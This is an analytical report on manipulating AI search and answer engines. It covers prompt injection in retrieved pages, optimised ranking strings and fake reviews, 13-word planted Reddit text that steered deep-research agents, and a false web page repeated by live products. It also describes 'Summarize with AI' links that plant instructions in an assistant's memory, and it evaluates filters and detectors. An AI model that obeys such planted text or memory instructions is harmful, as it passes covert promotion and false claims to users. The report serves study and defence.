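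The most direct technique is prompt injection, in which a retrieved page contains text that imitates an instruction, which the language model may follow. This is possible because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved pages all as text.

Two early studies showed that commercial AI systems could be manipulated. Martinez reports that Pfrommer and colleagues (2024) raised products by about three places on a version of Perplexity's search model available to developers. Nestaas and colleagues (2025) increased how often a system recommended an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. They also made models choose some plugins (add-on tools) up to 7.2 times as often.

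Both studies controlled what the model read. Pfrommer and colleagues gave the system the addresses of their pages, so they did not test whether it would have found them on its own. The products have also changed since, so the results show that the weakness existed but not how common it is now.

Nestaas and colleagues also used instructions to the model to downgrade a competitor. When several sellers attacked at once, they faced the prisoner's dilemma that Hu later modelled.

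Newer methods avoid obvious commands. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, used a language model to draft an argument for ranking a chosen product higher. They added the draft to the product's listing, had the target model rank the products, and revised the draft until the ranking was close to the one they wanted. One version of the text reads like reasoning about the choice, and another imitates a customer review.

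The test covered 15 product categories and four commercial models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3. The version of the attack that worked best on each model put the promoted product first in 80.3% of trials. Reasoning worked better on GPT-4o and Claude 4, while fake reviews worked better on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3. These models are much larger than most of those in the GEO experiments, so size alone does not protect a ranker.

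The 80.3% figure still overstates what a seller could expect. As Martinez notes, the models received a fixed list of ten products with the target always last. Jin and colleagues could also test each draft immediately on the same list. On a live engine, a seller would have to publish each version and wait for the engine to fetch it, while competitors' pages and the list changed.

### What filters catch

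A search company can try to remove manipulative text before the model ranks anything. Nimase and colleagues tested three kinds of filter on their 15 methods. Their GEO-Bench is unrelated to Aggarwal's collection of the same name.

The first filter looks for promotional expressions such as "best" and "top choice". The second measures perplexity, which is how unexpected a text's words are to a language model. The third uses a language model to judge whether each description contains material meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. The researchers set the third filter's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions, about the same share as the first.

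The table shows the average rise in rank as a share of the largest possible rise, and how much of that rise remained after the filters replaced flagged descriptions with the originals.

| Method | Rise without a filter | Edits flagged by the judge | Rise left after the judge | Rise left after the keyword filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed string (StealthRank) | 0.031 | 100% | 0 | −0.005 |
| Repeated testing, Llama as author | 0.179 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.098 |
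| Repeated testing, Qwen as author | 0.177 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.095 |
| All rewriting styles combined | 0.125 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.042 |
| Added statistics | 0.090 | 74% | 0.021 | 0.071 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.047 |

In one example, StealthRank, one of the gradient-based methods, produced a garbled string that ended in a direct instruction to the ranker. In repeated testing, a language model writes additions and refines the ones that rank best. This moved about a quarter of the products into first place, after an average of 74 to 81 test rankings each.

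The perplexity filter is useful only against the computed strings. Text from every other method in the table was more predictable than the original description, so the filter would let it through. The keyword check and the judge caught different things. Combining them limited the rise to at most 0.081 for repeated testing and at most 0.046 for the rewriting styles, but also flagged 10% of the original descriptions.

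Such filters would also penalise honest sellers unevenly. When the researchers set the judge to flag 5% of the originals in four collections, it flagged 43% of those in the fifth. The keyword filter flagged 20% of the texts in a collection that included news and debate articles, which use words like "first" and "leading" for ordinary reasons. None of the manipulators knew about the judge or tried to get past it, so a real manipulator might evade it more often.

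### Pages that anyone can edit

A seller whose own site never reaches the model can add text to a page that does. Zhang and colleagues studied this with deep-research agents, AI systems that run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. The agents write their own queries, which vary from run to run, so a spammer cannot know exactly what they will search for. But if the same few pages keep coming up, the spammer can add text to those pages without predicting the queries.

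The study used 176 questions in 11 topics, such as antivirus software, brunch in Detroit, dating apps for divorced men over 50, and how to cancel an internet contract with Comcast. The researchers chose topics where they expected many user-written pages and a motive for manipulation, so the results do not represent searches in general. They ran the questions through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which all used Google results and GPT-4o-mini.

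Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from eight platforms for user-written content. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved at least one such page for two or more questions. OmniThink returned the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners.

Reddit supplied 54% to 71% of the user-written pages, followed by YouTube and Facebook. Wikipedia and four other platforms together supplied less than 9%, even though Reddit and Wikipedia are the main examples in the paper's abstract.

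Commercial agents differed widely in how often they cited user-written pages. For the same questions, such pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports, and 19 reports cited the same video about cancelling a Comcast contract. Only three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations were to user-written pages. It may have read more of them than it cited, but its citations show few ways a planted comment could have entered its reports.

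Ordinary AI search may also rely on these pages less than Google does. *Navigating the Shift* found that, across 300 queries about consumer electronics, social and community sites made up 34% of Google's results, 8% of GPT-4o's sources and 1% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. The risk therefore depends on the AI product and the subject of the query.

### What thirteen words did

Zhang and colleagues intercepted the search results on their way to the agent and, if a chosen page was among them, added text to it, so nothing was posted online. For each topic they invented a product or service, had a language model write a passage recommending it, and shortened the passage to about 13 words. They showed the model only 80% of the topic's questions, so the text also had to work for questions it was not written for.

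In the main test, they altered one page per topic for each agent. The chance that a report mentions the invented product is the chance that the search returns the altered page, multiplied by the chance of a mention once it has:

$$P(\text{mention})=P(\text{returned})\times P(\text{mention}\mid\text{returned})$$

| Agent | Altered page returned | Mention, if returned | Mention, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
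| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

When the search returned the altered page, 38% to 51% of reports mentioned the invented product. Across all reports, the share was 22% to 37%. The abstract describes the first range simply as the share of reports that cited the planted text. No report mentioned an invented product without receiving the altered text, so the planted text caused all the mentions.

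Altering three pages per topic raised the overall share to between 33% and 46%. Longer text also led to more mentions. On the topic of cancelling a Comcast contract, an eight-word text led to mentions in 15% to 43% of the reports that received it. With about 21 words, the share rose to 100% for Co-STORM, 89% for STORM and 50% for OmniThink.

OmniThink was the hardest to manipulate, probably because it passes on only the three passages most similar to each section of its report. Co-STORM, by contrast, adds everything it retrieves to its notes.

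The subject mattered too. When Co-STORM received the altered page, it recommended an invented brunch restaurant 89% of the time but an invented cryptocurrency only 30%. Each figure comes from about ten reports, but the difference fits the finding that models rely less on retrieved text when their training covered the subject well. GPT-4o-mini's training data surely covered Bitcoin and probably included much less about brunch in Detroit.

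### How realistic the test was

The 13-word test assumes that the planted text appears in the search snippet, the short description under a link. Snippets in the study were about 25 words long, so the planted text made up roughly a third of the altered snippet, but typically only 0.1% to 3.1% of all the words the agent received. A real Reddit thread can contain thousands of words, and Google might never choose a new comment for the snippet.

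Zhang and colleagues also tested whole threads, which avoids this problem. For each topic, they added about 130 words to the end of each of three Reddit threads, which were typically about 1,000 words long. When the search returned an altered thread, 30% to 53% of the reports mentioned the product. Across all reports, 18% to 31% did. This test is probably the better guide to agents that read full pages, although the planted text was ten times as long as in the other test.

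The researchers also chose their target pages by looking at what each agent had retrieved for the same questions. A real spammer would have to guess from ordinary Google searches and would probably choose less well. The experiment posted nothing, so it also left out moderation and the delay before Google notices a change, two points at which many real attempts would fail.

The researchers did not test the commercial agents, because they could not intercept the agents' searches and considered it unethical to publish false text on the live web. The headline of 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* therefore goes further than the evidence. The experiment shows that planted text is very effective once an agent receives it, but it did not measure how easily a spammer can get that text to an agent.

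Moderators already see people trying to manipulate AI answers. 404 Media reports that someone in a Reddit group about biohacking asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from an app. After people commented, the poster added a link to the app. The moderator believed that the app's makers had written the post and used automated accounts for some of the replies. Reddit told 404 Media that it has detected and removed manipulated content for 20 years and will ask accounts it suspects are automated to prove that a person runs them.

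### Recommending a supplement that does not exist

After a draft of the study became public, moderators of Reddit groups about supplements said they were already dealing with such attempts and had changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then ran a separate test on supplements. They collected 460 questions from posts in these groups, mostly about substances with little reliable evidence. The planted text was a short fake testimonial from someone who had been disappointed by the substance and switched to an invented one.

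Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 of the 460 questions, and 46 of its reports mentioned the invented substance. That is 10% of all reports and 46% of those that received the text. The overall rate is lower than in the main test because the questions were more varied, so the same pages came up less often.

A 10% rate is still serious for a health question. In one example, the report gave real figures for how many users were satisfied with a drug, then added that some had switched to the invented substance for better results. A reader who checked the citation would have found what looked like a patient's own account.

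### Blocking, screening and comparing

Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of defence. The simplest, excluding the eight user-content platforms, stops the attack completely on those sites but not on smaller forums. They conclude that the exclusion makes reports worse, but the measured loss was small. Co-STORM's average quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

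The researchers argue that these scores mainly reflect how well the model writes and do not measure what readers lose when first-hand accounts disappear. That loss is plausible, since someone trying to cancel a contract may learn more from other customers than from the company, but the study does not demonstrate it. The researchers also tested blocking only on Co-STORM, and it might harm OmniThink more, since OmniThink retrieves fewer pages.

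The study next examined the retrieved text for signs of manipulation. Filtering by perplexity, which removes text with unusual wording, failed here too because the planted sentences were more fluent than genuine comments. Such a filter would have deleted real users' posts and kept the advertising. Having a language model check every user-written result would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, and checking every result would add 33% to 61%. The study does not measure how many planted texts such a check would catch.

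Finally, the researchers compared each manipulated report with the clean report for the same question. These pairs were more alike than clean reports for different questions on the same topic, so the comparison did not expose the manipulation. This is a weak test, because two reports on the same question should resemble each other anyway, but it does confirm that the planted text changed only a small part of the report, which makes the change hard for a reader to notice.

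Moderators have the same difficulty. Zhang, a researcher, told 404 Media that a planted restaurant recommendation looks the same as a genuine one, and that a forum cannot ban people from recommending restaurants.

### Cost, detection and the need to be retrieved

| | Persuasive rewriting | Text aimed at the model | Text planted on other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | As little as one model call per page | From one handwritten sentence to thousands of computing steps | A short comment and an account that moderators do not remove |
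| Detection | Hard, especially when only the tone changes | Easy for computed strings, harder for fake reviews and reasoning | Hard, because genuine users write similar comments |
| Retrieval | The owner's page must reach the model, and rewriting may make this less likely | The altered page must reach the model | Someone else's page must reach the model, and it often already does |

More computation does not reliably make an attack stronger. In the experiments by Nimase and colleagues, StealthRank used about 430 hours of graphics-processor time and had almost no effect, while the repeated-testing method used about 300 hours and worked best. Rewriting in an authoritative tone took one model call per product and had nearly half the effect of repeated testing.

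The studies' success rates are not comparable. The 80.3% for fake reviews and reasoning comes from a fixed list that already included the product, while the 22% to 37% for planted text includes cases where the search missed the altered page. If a live engine retrieved a seller's own page for one question in twenty, an 80% success rate after retrieval would put the product first for 4% of questions.

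Planted text suits a new or obscure seller best. A large retailer whose pages already rank well can rewrite them at little risk, but it might lose its reputation if caught giving hidden instructions to a model. An unknown supplement company has no ranking to build on and little reputation to lose. Its planted comments can also use the other two techniques, persuasive wording and text written for the model. If moderators delete a comment, the company loses only the few minutes spent writing it.

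## What has happened in live AI search products?

Zhang and colleagues kept their planted sentences off the public web by adding them to search results in transit. In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, instead tested live AI products by publishing a false page to see which of them would repeat its claims. He chose a subject where a mistake would harm nobody.

### A contest that never took place

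Germain described the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a podcast interview from 4 March 2026. He got the idea from the SEO executive Lily Ray, who told him that companies were changing AI answers just by posting articles on their own websites. So he put a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal site, which gets little traffic. The page ranked him first in a South Dakota contest, ahead of some invented reporters and some real ones who had let him use their names. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he credited himself with eating 7.5 hot dogs at an event that does not exist.

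Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. Gizmodo reports that the Gemini app and AI Overviews copied Germain's text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the ranking, but it may only have been slower to find the page.

The subject made the products easy to fool. Almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so Germain's page had no competition, and the models had probably learned nothing in training that contradicted it. The result shows that these products would state a claim based on one unsupported page, but not that such a page could outweigh dozens of honest ones on a popular question.

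Another reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, soon published a page about a later, also invented, contest in Paris and listed herself in first place, but the AI answer still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because the BBC and several blogs had mentioned his victory by then. If he is right, the BBC article helped to keep the claim in the answers even though it explained that the victory was false.

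When Gizmodo ran its own checks, the answers had changed. AI Overviews answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. After more prompting, it mentioned a case of misinformation but did not name Germain. ChatGPT first gave a list of hypothetical champions. When Gizmodo asked for real information, ChatGPT rejected the claim as coming from a single misleading or humorous source, and linked to Germain's page and to articles about the experiment.

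Those links suggest that the correction may have come from journalists' articles about the trick, which ChatGPT could retrieve once they were published, so OpenAI may not have needed to fix anything. Most false pages never receive that much attention. Germain had also invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When the Scientific American presenter searched for them during the interview, AI Overviews described two of them as real. Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it.

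Companies have used the same weakness to sell products. Gizmodo lists several of Germain's examples, including a brand of cannabis gummies that AI described as free from side effects. Answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies that sell gold for retirement accounts came from press releases promoting the businesses that ranked highly.

### Companies that rank themselves first

Germain's page was a joke version of a self-ranking list, a common marketing format in which a company compares its product with its competitors' on a "best of" page and puts its own first. An AI answer engine may retrieve such a page because its title closely matches the question, and then use the ranking as if an independent reviewer had written it.

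Ray explains in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that these lists had little competition at first. Most businesses hadn't wanted to show customers anything so openly biased, so few pages directly answered questions such as "what is the best help desk software?" Then companies noticed that AI engines used the lists. The shopping platform Shopify published more than 100 pages that ranked it first for different purposes, although it now seems to be removing many of them.

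To see how fast the format had spread, Ray collected 184 self-ranking pages from 146 software brands. She estimated when each page appeared by finding the first month it received visitors from search, using data from Ahrefs, a company that sells SEO tools. The number of new pages rose sharply in 2025. The sample probably exaggerates the rise because she drew it from pages that AI Overviews used in 2026, which leaves out older lists that had already disappeared.

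Estimates of how common self-promotional lists are depend on what researchers count. Minuttia and Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study* covers 18,084 software questions on Google, AI Overviews, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. Between 34% and 47% of the list articles these products cited were self-promotional. Of those, 87% ranked the publisher's product first, and only 16% clearly disclosed the connection. The self-promotional share ranged from 12% to 76% across software categories.

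As a share of all citations, the lists are much less common. Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis*, which tracked software questions on six AI products from December 2025 to February 2026, found that they made up about 4% of citations in ChatGPT and 10% to 11% in the other products. Germain told Scientific American that ChatGPT cites a company's self-ranking list in about 44% of cases, but that figure probably counts all "best of" lists, including those by independent reviewers.

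Some of the companies had already begun to drop in ordinary search results. Ray reported in *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?* in February 2026 that several large brands had declined sharply the month before. She later examined more than 40 affected sites, whose traffic had started to fall around 20 January. Many had published hundreds or thousands of self-ranking pages, and the sections containing those pages did particularly badly.

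Ray inferred from this that Google had changed how it treats the lists. But most of the sites had also mass-produced AI-written articles and other pages aimed at search traffic, and any of these could have caused the losses. Many sites later lost traffic across their whole domains, and the decline accelerated during Google's general ranking update in May 2026. A company that publishes such lists therefore risks fewer visits to its honest pages too.

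### Instructions saved in an assistant's memory

A self-ranking list works only if the engine retrieves it. On 10 February 2026 Microsoft described a method that doesn't depend on retrieval and instead uses the "Summarize with AI" buttons found on many websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in, because most major assistants accept text in a web address. In the cases Microsoft found, the summary request the visitor expected also contained an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in later conversations.

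Many assistants save facts about their users between conversations, such as a preference for formal language. If the assistant saves the company's instruction too, one click could affect a recommendation months later. The instruction also arrives as the user's message, unlike a prompt injection in a retrieved page, so an assistant that treats website text as untrusted may still follow it.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 such requests from 31 companies. The companies were all real businesses, in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. One sold security products. Some requests contained complete advertising copy. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools, including a web page that creates the links for people who cannot program. The tools' makers advertised them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

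These numbers count attempts, not how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether it changed anyone's decision. Microsoft's main example, a finance director who chooses a cloud supplier because of a planted memory, is hypothetical. Microsoft also found that success varied between assistants, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. However, most of these buttons are probably on web pages, so a search of email links would miss many of them.

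A search company cannot undo this kind of manipulation by lowering a site's rank. The saved instruction stays with the user until the user or the assistant's maker removes it, even if the site no longer appears in search.

### Citations without recommendations

Ray next examined whether self-ranking lists still got their publishers recommended. She chose 100 questions asking for the best product in a category of business software. She used Claude to collect Google's AI Overviews for 15 April, 15 May and 8 June 2026 from an Ahrefs archive. For each answer, she recorded separately whether Google cited a company's own list and whether the answer named that company as a good choice.

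Google showed an AI Overview for 80 of the 100 questions. The answers cited 323 self-ranking lists, and in 224 cases (69%) they did not recommend the company that published the list. The table shows some of her examples.

| Question | Publishers that Google cited but did not recommend | Brands that Google recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Best help desk software | Pylon, Crisp | Zendesk, Freshdesk, Help Scout |
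| Best task management software | TMetric | Todoist, Asana, Trello, ClickUp |
| Best survey software | Pollfish | Qualtrics, SurveyMonkey, Google Forms, Typeform |
| Best project management software | Wrike, Paymo, Celoxis, Kanbanchi | Asana, Monday, ClickUp, Notion |

The publishers' own lists had named these competitors, usually in lower positions. Ray concludes that citing a list can help the rivals it names. The examples are weak evidence, because Zendesk and Asana are market leaders that almost any comparison would mention. Google might have recommended them without using the smaller companies' pages. Lists that praised an obscure competitor would be a better test.

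The 69% figure also needs a baseline. If, for example, 20 companies sold a type of software and each answer recommended four, a company chosen at random would miss out 80% of the time, so one that missed out 69% of the time would be doing better than average. The lists might still help their publishers even though most of them fail. Because the first answers date from April, the study cannot show whether Google treated the lists differently before then.

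Ray found that the recommended brands were usually better known. For "best HR software", they had many more links from other sites than the two publishers that Google cited but did not recommend. Monday, a project management company with links from about 75,000 domains, published a list of customer management software that ranked its own product, and Google both cited and recommended the company. There were exceptions, such as Paylocity, which had many links but was not recommended. One of Ray's measures of reputation is circular, because it counts how often AI Overviews already mention a brand.

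If Google now relies more on a brand's reputation elsewhere, it has returned to the idea behind PageRank. But a model might also favour famous brands simply because of its training, and the recommendations would look much the same either way.

Some answers now also contain warnings. When Ray asked about the best SEO experts, the answer in AI Overviews included a warning that the industry was full of self-proclaimed ones. Claude's answers often include a similar warning. Robertson and colleagues found that Google had stopped showing its older warnings about unreliable results by August 2024, so warnings in AI answers may partly replace them. But Ray gives only a few examples, and a warning that a model happens to generate is less dependable than a fixed one.

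### Conflicting measurements

By October, self-ranking lists appeared to be less effective. Ray again measured 100 business software questions and found that AI Overviews cited the lists 38% less often. Of the answers that did cite one, 83% did not recommend its publisher (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*).

The two changes compound. In the June study, 31 of every 100 citations came with a recommendation. If the 38% fall in citations started from the June level, the same questions would now produce 62 citations for every 100 before, and about 17% of those, or 10 or 11, would come with a recommendation. The number of citations that came with a recommendation would therefore have fallen by about two thirds. This estimate is rough because the June percentage is a share of lists and the October one is a share of answers.

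Two other companies saw a similar trend. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* analysed more than two million citations for a constant set of questions and found that citations of lists fell 30% in a month. Makosiewicz (2026), in *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)*, used four months of Ahrefs data and found that AI can cite a company's promotional page and then recommend a competitor. Ray's June study used the same Ahrefs product, so an error in that data could affect both studies.

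Other evidence suggests that the lists still help. In September, the analytics company Scrunch reported that AI answers mentioned a brand 39% of the time when they cited its own list, compared with 19% otherwise. They recommended the brand 7% of the time when they cited its list and 4% otherwise, according to Rijo (2026), in *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds*. Scrunch and Ray therefore agree that a self-ranking list usually fails, but Scrunch's comparison suggests that having one is better than having none.

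Scrunch's comparison does not prove that the lists caused the difference. When a question is about payroll, an engine is more likely both to cite a payroll company's list and to mention the company. To separate the list's effect from the topic's, someone would have to publish lists for some randomly chosen products and not for others.

List articles remain common in ordinary search results. Growth Memo's *Has Google demoted listicles?*, published by the SEO analyst Kevin Indig in August, found no universal penalty against them. In Indig's data, which covered 5.32 million results, list articles of some kind appeared on 55.1% of first pages. *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the typical list by a software vendor had gained 38% in traffic since January. This figure is unrelated to the 38% in Ray's study, which concerns citations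 in AI Overviews.

Indig's result could hold even if Google penalised the worst offenders. Ray's January sites had published lists in bulk, whereas a typical vendor may have only a few. Indig's data also come from a single collection of search results. If he measured traffic only for lists that still ranked in August, he missed the ones Google had already removed, and the remaining lists would look healthy.

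Everyone who produces these numbers has a commercial interest in them. Ray runs an SEO consultancy, is a vice-president at the marketing agency Amsive, and has spent much of 2026 advising companies whose sites Google had demoted. Clients have more reason to buy such advice if they believe Google punishes these tactics. She also gave Germain his tip and spoke to other journalists who covered the problem, so the press coverage is not independent of her research. Ahrefs, Peec and Scrunch sell tools that track how brands appear in AI answers. These interests do not all favour the same conclusion, but no disinterested group has yet repeated the measurements.

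On balance, Google's AI Overviews seem to have become less likely to rely on a little-known software company's claims about its own quality. There is much less evidence about other subjects and AI products.

### New rules and four spam updates

On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers. A page can now break the rules by distorting an AI answer, even if it never ranks highly in ordinary results. Southern (2026) argues in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that this rule is difficult to enforce at the source.

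Google usually penalises spam by demoting or removing a page or a site. This works when a company fills its own site with self-ranking lists, but if the company plants a comment on Reddit, demoting the page also punishes everyone else in the discussion. Self-ranking lists are also a borderline case, because a business is free to praise its own products. One biased comparison is harder to call spam than a thousand.

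Google has also released spam updates more often. Ray (2026), in *Prediction*, counts four in 2026 (March, June, August and September), compared with one in 2025. The interval between updates had shrunk to 37 days by September. Frequent updates leave manipulators less time to profit, but the count does not show that Google removed more spam, because it might have divided the same work into smaller releases.

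Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* that the September update began on the 24th and applied worldwide in every language. It took 13 days and 16 hours to complete, compared with 19.5 hours for the March update, according to *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion* (Rijo, 2026). A longer rollout does not necessarily change more results. When Google introduced Panda and Penguin, it gave the share of queries whose results changed. In September it announced only the update's reach and expected duration, so outsiders had to infer anything else from changes in rankings.

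That was unusually hard in September. *Google September 2026 Spam Update Phase Two Hit September 30th* (Schwartz, 2026) suggested that one wave of sites lost rank between 25 and 27 September and another on the 30th. It includes a chart from MozCast, which measures how much Google's rankings change each day. But rank trackers were receiving false results from Google at the time. These increased suddenly at AccuRanker on the day the update began and peaked at Nozzle on the day of the supposed second wave.

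Some of the apparent movement may therefore have appeared only in the results that tracking companies received. Real demotions could have happened on the same days, and site owners can check their visitor records for losses. The same problem could affect measurements of AI Overviews, including Ray's in October, if they relied on automated searches from those weeks.

Rijo reports that Google then updated its advice to publishers on 1 October, adding that checking the facts in AI-generated content by hand was "critical". In its guidance, Google now also treats invented authors with false credentials as deception. At an event in Barcelona that week, Gary Illyes, who works on Google Search, said that mass-produced content was becoming a bigger problem than link spam.

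Ray took these changes as signs that a major ranking update was close. She had also predicted in December 2025 that Google would act against AI-generated content in 2026, and the March spam update followed three months later. Google updates its ranking several times a year, so a forecast that broad was likely to come true.

Southern (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example*, that Google's marketing account had told chief marketing officers to stop producing "top 10" lists. The account said companies' own content was making them invisible in search. This advice was not a new spam rule, and Google's search systems may treat the lists more leniently than it implied.

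### How long a tactic lasts

Germain's page affected AI answers within a day, and press coverage probably shortened the time it worked. Self-ranking lists, which spread quickly during 2025, worked for longer. Some of the heaviest users lost search traffic in January 2026, and by the spring most citations in Ray's sample did not lead to a recommendation. A company that started early may have benefited for about a year. Demand Media had nearly five years between its founding and Panda, so Google responded faster this time, although nobody can date the start of either tactic exactly.

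A year is long enough to make a profit, because the revenue from one new business customer might cover the cost of hundreds of comparison pages. Established companies have more to lose, but the threat of a penalty did not deter several well-known brands from publishing these lists in bulk.

Ray reports that several companies already openly sell favourable mentions, or places in other publishers' "best of" lists, to influence AI answers. They usually don't mention labelling these as advertising. If Google gives more weight to what the rest of the web writes about a brand, paid mentions become more valuable, as paid links did after PageRank. Google has said that seeking inauthentic mentions is less helpful than it might seem. A paid mention without a link is harder to detect than a paid link because the page's code contains nothing to check.

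AI Overviews now also cite Reddit much more often for questions containing the word "best", according to Ray. That may give people better advice than a company's own list, but it also gives marketers more reason to post on Reddit under false names.

Outsiders can collect sample answers, but they don't know how many people received each one or bought something because of it. When a recommendation disappears, they cannot tell whether Google changed its ranking, replaced the model or retrieved different pages. Sample answers are of little help with assistants that remember their users. A researcher who opens a new account and asks for the best accounting software will not see the answer given to someone whose assistant's memory was altered when they clicked a manipulative summary button.

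## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Google's spam policies have covered the manipulation of AI answers since May 2026, but Google can only punish the cases it finds. A search company can look for manipulation in a page's text, in the links and accounts that promote the page, or in the page's effect on an answer. Each method catches some manipulation but also harms some honest site owners. The published success rates are probably too high, because most tests used attackers who did not know about the defence.

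### Improbable wording

A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model rates as improbable. For a passage of $n$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i)\right)$$

where $p(t_i)$ is the probability the model gave to token $t_i$ on the basis of the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Ordinary prose usually scores low, and a computed string of gibberish scores very high.

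A short string of gibberish hardly changes the average for a long product description. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) therefore split each text into windows of ten tokens and judged it by its worst window. They tested the filter on 1,152 product listings and web passages containing fake reasoning or fake reviews produced with Jin and colleagues' method. It caught only 3% of the fake reasoning and 5% of the fake reviews, because both were fluent.

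The filter did better against computed strings, but only after adjustment. With the threshold Yu and colleagues chose for their own data, it caught 22% of the strings released with StealthRank. A much lower threshold, fitted to the StealthRank data, would have caught 23% to 63%, depending on which model produced the strings, while flagging 1% of honest descriptions. A company would therefore have to calibrate the filter on its own pages.

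### Text that argues

SCI-Defense uses perplexity as one of three checks. In the most important check, a language model scores each text from 0 to 1 for five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a guided story that ends in a verdict. The third looks for listings with unusually many query words, specifications and uses compared with their competitors. Yu and colleagues dropped a fourth check, which measured how similar the listings were, because it lowered the detection rate.

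In practice the strongest device decides the result. If its score $m$ is at least 0.65, the text gets an overall score of at least

$$0.5+0.6\,(m-0.65)$$

and the system flags anything that scores 0.55 or more. A device rated 0.7 gives 0.53, which usually passes, while one rated 0.8 gives 0.59, which does not. One fake review in the test described trying several car hoses and criticised two competitors by name. It had moved its product from tenth place to first. The judge gave it 0.9 for its guided story, so the system moved it to the bottom of the list.

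The table compares SCI-Defense with simpler detectors on the same texts.

| Detector | Fake reasoning caught | Fake reviews caught | Honest texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 2.8% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Classifier for harmful content | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| List of typical phrases | 88.9% | 34.4% | 19.6% |
| More than 3,437 characters | 87.2% | 80.2% | 1.1% |
| SCI-Defense | 89.6% | 96.2% | 1.2% |

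Counting characters worked almost as well, because the attacks were typically over three times as long as honest texts. When Yu and colleagues cut the attacks to an honest length, the character count became useless. SCI-Defense could still tell most of them from honest text, but at its normal threshold it stopped few of the successful ones. The cuts also weakened the attacks, which reached the top three 17.5% to 19% of the time, down from 51%. An attacker who fears detection can therefore use a shorter but less effective text.

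SCI-Defense was also worse at detection outside shopping. It caught 98% of the fake reasoning and all the fake reviews in product listings, but only 50% and 77% respectively in web passages, where the arguments sounded less like a sales pitch. It nearly always missed text that listed every possible user and use of a product, a tactic that improved the product's rank for 17.5% of queries. It also caught only 2% to 3% of rewrites that added invented statistics or a confident tone, though these seldom changed the ranking in this test.

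A shopping site could instead paraphrase or shorten every listing before ranking. On a subset of 105 successful attacks, paraphrasing blocked 98, and shortening and SCI-Defense each blocked 104. But paraphrasing also pushed 4.0% of honest listings out of the top three, and shortening pushed out 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense. Shortening needs no extra model calls, while the other two need one for each listing.

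These results may not carry over to other models, because the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the text. A larger model from the same family made almost the same decisions when it judged the text. Yu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the five devices and kept each just below the threshold. They also have a commercial interest in the result, because TopCited.ai, a company listed among their affiliations, already uses the system.

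### When manipulation is rare

A detector that wrongly flags only a small share of honest pages can still be wrong about most of the pages it flags. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 pages are manipulated, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 of the 100 manipulated pages and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged pages, or about 15%, are manipulated.

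SCI-Defense has a lower false alarm rate, but it has the same problem. About 90% of its flags would be correct if one listing in ten were manipulated, but about 44% if one in a hundred were. Yu and colleagues warn that a large catalogue would produce many false flags.

The same detector's flags are more often correct when spam is common. Google (2023) reported that a significant portion of the pages it discovers are spam, but that more than 99% of visits from its search results are spam-free. If 40% of newly discovered pages were spam, the detector in the example would be right about 92% of the pages it flagged. Filtering pages when they are discovered therefore harms fewer honest owners for each spam page removed. Spam that reaches the results is harder to remove without mistakes because it is rarer there.

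A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the pages flagged in the example also had to fail a second test of this kind with the same error rates, 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the two tests together would catch 81 of the 100 manipulated pages instead of 90. Two tests based on the same text will often make the same mistakes, so a better second check would use different evidence, such as who published the page.

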